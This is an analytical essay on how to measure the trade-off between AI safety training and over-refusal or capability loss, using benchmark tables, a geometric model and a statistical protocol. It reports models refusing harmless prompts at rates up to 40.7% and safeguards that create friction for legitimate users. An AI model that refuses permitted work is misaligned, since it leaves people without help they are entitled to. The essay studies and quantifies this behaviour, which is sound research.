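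The helpfulness score is also hard to compare across models, because Yuan and colleagues calculated it only over safe responses. Suppose one model gives a safe answer rated 4 and an unsafe answer, so its helpfulness is 4. A second model gives the same safe answer but replaces the unsafe one with a safe answer rated 2. Its helpfulness is 3, even though the only change was an improvement. This effect tends to lower the safer model's score, so it probably doesn't explain the gain on dual-use prompts.

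OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It describes this as a deliberately conservative start that can create friction for legitimate users. To measure the tradeoff, we also need to know how many more legitimate requests the safeguards block. OpenAI already publishes curves for GPT-5.6 that show how performance changes with the amount of reasoning, instead of a single score. A similar plot that varied the strictness of the safeguards would show how many more legitimate requests are blocked as protection increases.

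### Why a scatter of different models isn't a frontier

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) compares models from four laboratories. Their results on the AgentHarm test and its harmless counterpart look like a standard tradeoff frontier, where models that do better on one test do worse on the other.

| Model | Attack success on harmful tasks (%) | Refusals of harmless tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
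| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.4 | 5.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0 | 37.5 |

Each safer model in the table also refuses more, so no model dominates another. But we can't tell from the table what would happen if Google gave Gemini more safety training. Gemini might reach 3% attack success with hardly any extra refusals, or only by refusing far more often than Muse Spark does. The models differ in their data, size, training and content policies, so the slope between two of them doesn't measure how much any intervention would increase refusals for a given gain in safety.

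The pattern also depends on the test. On Meta's chat prompts about cyber misuse, Gemini had lower attack success and fewer false refusals than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so it dominated both models.

A scatter plot can also hide a real tradeoff. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited many models and found almost no relation between how often they refuse harmless prompts and how often they comply with harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata refused 40.70% and complied with 11.70%.

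Developers can face a tradeoff between harmful compliance and false refusals even when the two rates rise together across models. Suppose a careful developer can reduce harmful compliance from 2% to 1% by letting false refusals rise from 1% to 3%, and a less careful one can reduce it from 15% to 10% by letting false refusals rise from 30% to 40%. Each faces a tradeoff, but the two rates are positively correlated across the four models. The audit's advice against summing up safety in a single number still holds, because both rates matter to users.

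Comparing successive versions from one developer isn't enough either. From Muse Spark 1.0 to 1.1, the jailbreak success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 25.2% to 0.5%, and false refusals on a set of harmless prompts fell from 8.0% to 4.8%. Both improved, but the new version is also more capable in many areas, so we can't tell how much of the change came from safety training. Meta keeps a "helpful-only" variant of Muse Spark 1.1, with no refusal training, for capability tests. Comparing that variant with the released model on the same tests is a much better way to measure the tax, though it gives only one point on the frontier.

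### Young's geometric model

Measuring a curve takes many training runs. Young proposes a model in which one angle determines the shape of the frontier. In this model, safety and capability are directions in a network's internal representations, given by unit vectors v and c with an angle α between them. Training shifts the representations by a vector δ of length at most B. The safety gain is ΔS = v·δ and the capability change is ΔC = c·δ.

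To change capability by ΔC, the shift must have a component of length |ΔC| along c. This leaves at most √(B² − ΔC²) for movement at right angles to c. The safety direction has a component of cos α along c and sin α at right angles to it, so the largest possible safety gain is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

This is half of an ellipse. Only the part from ΔC = B cos α, where safety is highest, to ΔC = B is a Pareto frontier, because both scores can still rise when ΔC is below B cos α.

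Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions. With one capability, the rate is cos² α. The table shows a test of that definition with B = 1.

| Angle | Capability change at highest safety | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
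| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The tax rate is the same at 60° and 120° because squaring the cosine removes its sign, but full safety training raises capability at 60° and lowers it at 120°. Young says that with a rate of 1, "any safety gain requires capability loss". This is true at 180°, but the rate is also 1 at 0°, where the formula becomes ΔS = ΔC and every safety gain comes with an equal capability gain. Young still calls the 0° case an unavoidable tradeoff.

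A developer who holds capability fixed can gain safety equal to B times the square root of 1 minus the tax rate. The tax rate can't predict which benchmarks will fall, and the cosine would be a better guide. A developer who relied on the rate for this might try to protect a skill that safety training would have improved.

The model suggests why the tax at a lenient target can be a poor guide to the tax at a strict one. At 120°, the developer can get 87% of the maximum safety gain with no loss of capability. Getting the last 13% reduces capability by half a unit, half of the largest capability change the budget allows.

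These results depend on strong assumptions. Safety and capability must respond linearly to the shift, so the model leaves out the curvature that causes problems for projection methods. Training must be able to produce a shift in any direction. The limit on length is a simplified KL penalty that weights all directions equally, although Young shows that the results also hold for unequal weights if we rescale the directions first.

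Model averaging is an easy way to test the linear assumption. Young assumes that averaging the parameters with weight α on the trained model multiplies the shift by α, so the averaged models should fall on a straight line between the two originals. If a developer plots five or six of them and they clearly form a curve, the linear assumption doesn't hold for changes of that size. Young also predicts that overlaps between safety and unrelated capabilities should shrink as networks get wider. For 40 unrelated capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, the expected contribution to the tax rate is about 40/4,096, or 1%. Overlaps that come from the data itself should remain. Young notes that the theory's agreement with earlier findings isn't evidence for it, because many other models would agree with them too.

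### A protocol for measuring the tax

All runs should start from the same checkpoint, ideally a model with the same general training as the final one but no safety training. They should also have the same compute budget, including the compute used to search for good settings. Otherwise a method may look better because its developer trained for longer or tried more options.

The developer then tunes every method equally and sweeps each method's main setting over a range wide enough to reach the strictest target of interest. Model averaging should be one of the baselines because it takes little compute.

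Over-refusal needs to be measured separately, because a capability test made of mathematics problems won't show that a model now refuses harmless questions about medicines. Canale's protocol therefore defines a safety target by maximum rates of violations and over-refusal and a maximum loss of capability, so that a model can't meet the target by refusing everything.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, shows why both error rates matter. Its developers varied the composition of the safety training data in steps from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% at the 50% step, but safety on new prompts had begun to decline at 40%. Over-refusal rose to 11.8% at 60%. These rates match 11, 2 and 4 refusals out of 34 prompts, so the final rise, a difference of two prompts, may be noise.

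Measuring rare violations takes far more prompts than that. If a model gives 10 harmful answers to 500 prompts, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 3.7%. Measuring a 2% rate to within half a point takes about 3,000 prompts. Capability tests have to be large as well. If safety training changes whether the model is right on 5% of the questions, a 500-question test gives a 95% margin of about 2 points on the tax, too wide to distinguish method A's tax of 1.5 points from zero. With 5,000 questions, the margin is about 0.6 points.

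The best of many noisy runs also looks better than it is. Suppose every run of a method has a true capability of 67, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will average about 68.2 among 5 runs and about 68.9 among 20. A method with 20 runs would therefore appear about 0.7 points better than an equally capable method with 5. Noise affects the safety axis too, where some runs will meet a 2% target only by luck.

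To avoid this, the developer selects settings using one set of prompts and reports results on another. New prompts remove the effect of lucky test results but not of lucky training runs, so the developer should also retrain the selected settings with new random seeds. The other settings don't need retraining. For example, searching six strengths and three learning rates for each of two methods takes 36 runs, and retraining four selected points per method with five seeds each adds 40.

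*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) is a good example of how to report repeated runs. It trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO using five seeds and measured refusals of harmless and toxic prompts. For its main evaluation, it reports each seed's refusal rate, the mean and the standard deviation. It also states that this spread excludes other uncertainties, such as the choice of dataset and benchmark prompts and whether the result would carry over to another model.

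The final report plots every selected point with its uncertainty on both axes and gives the tax at targets the developer chose before seeing the results. In the invented example, the entry for method A might read, "Method A lost 1.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.1, five seeds) at the target of at most 10% violations and 5% over-refusal. It did not reach the target of at most 1% violations."
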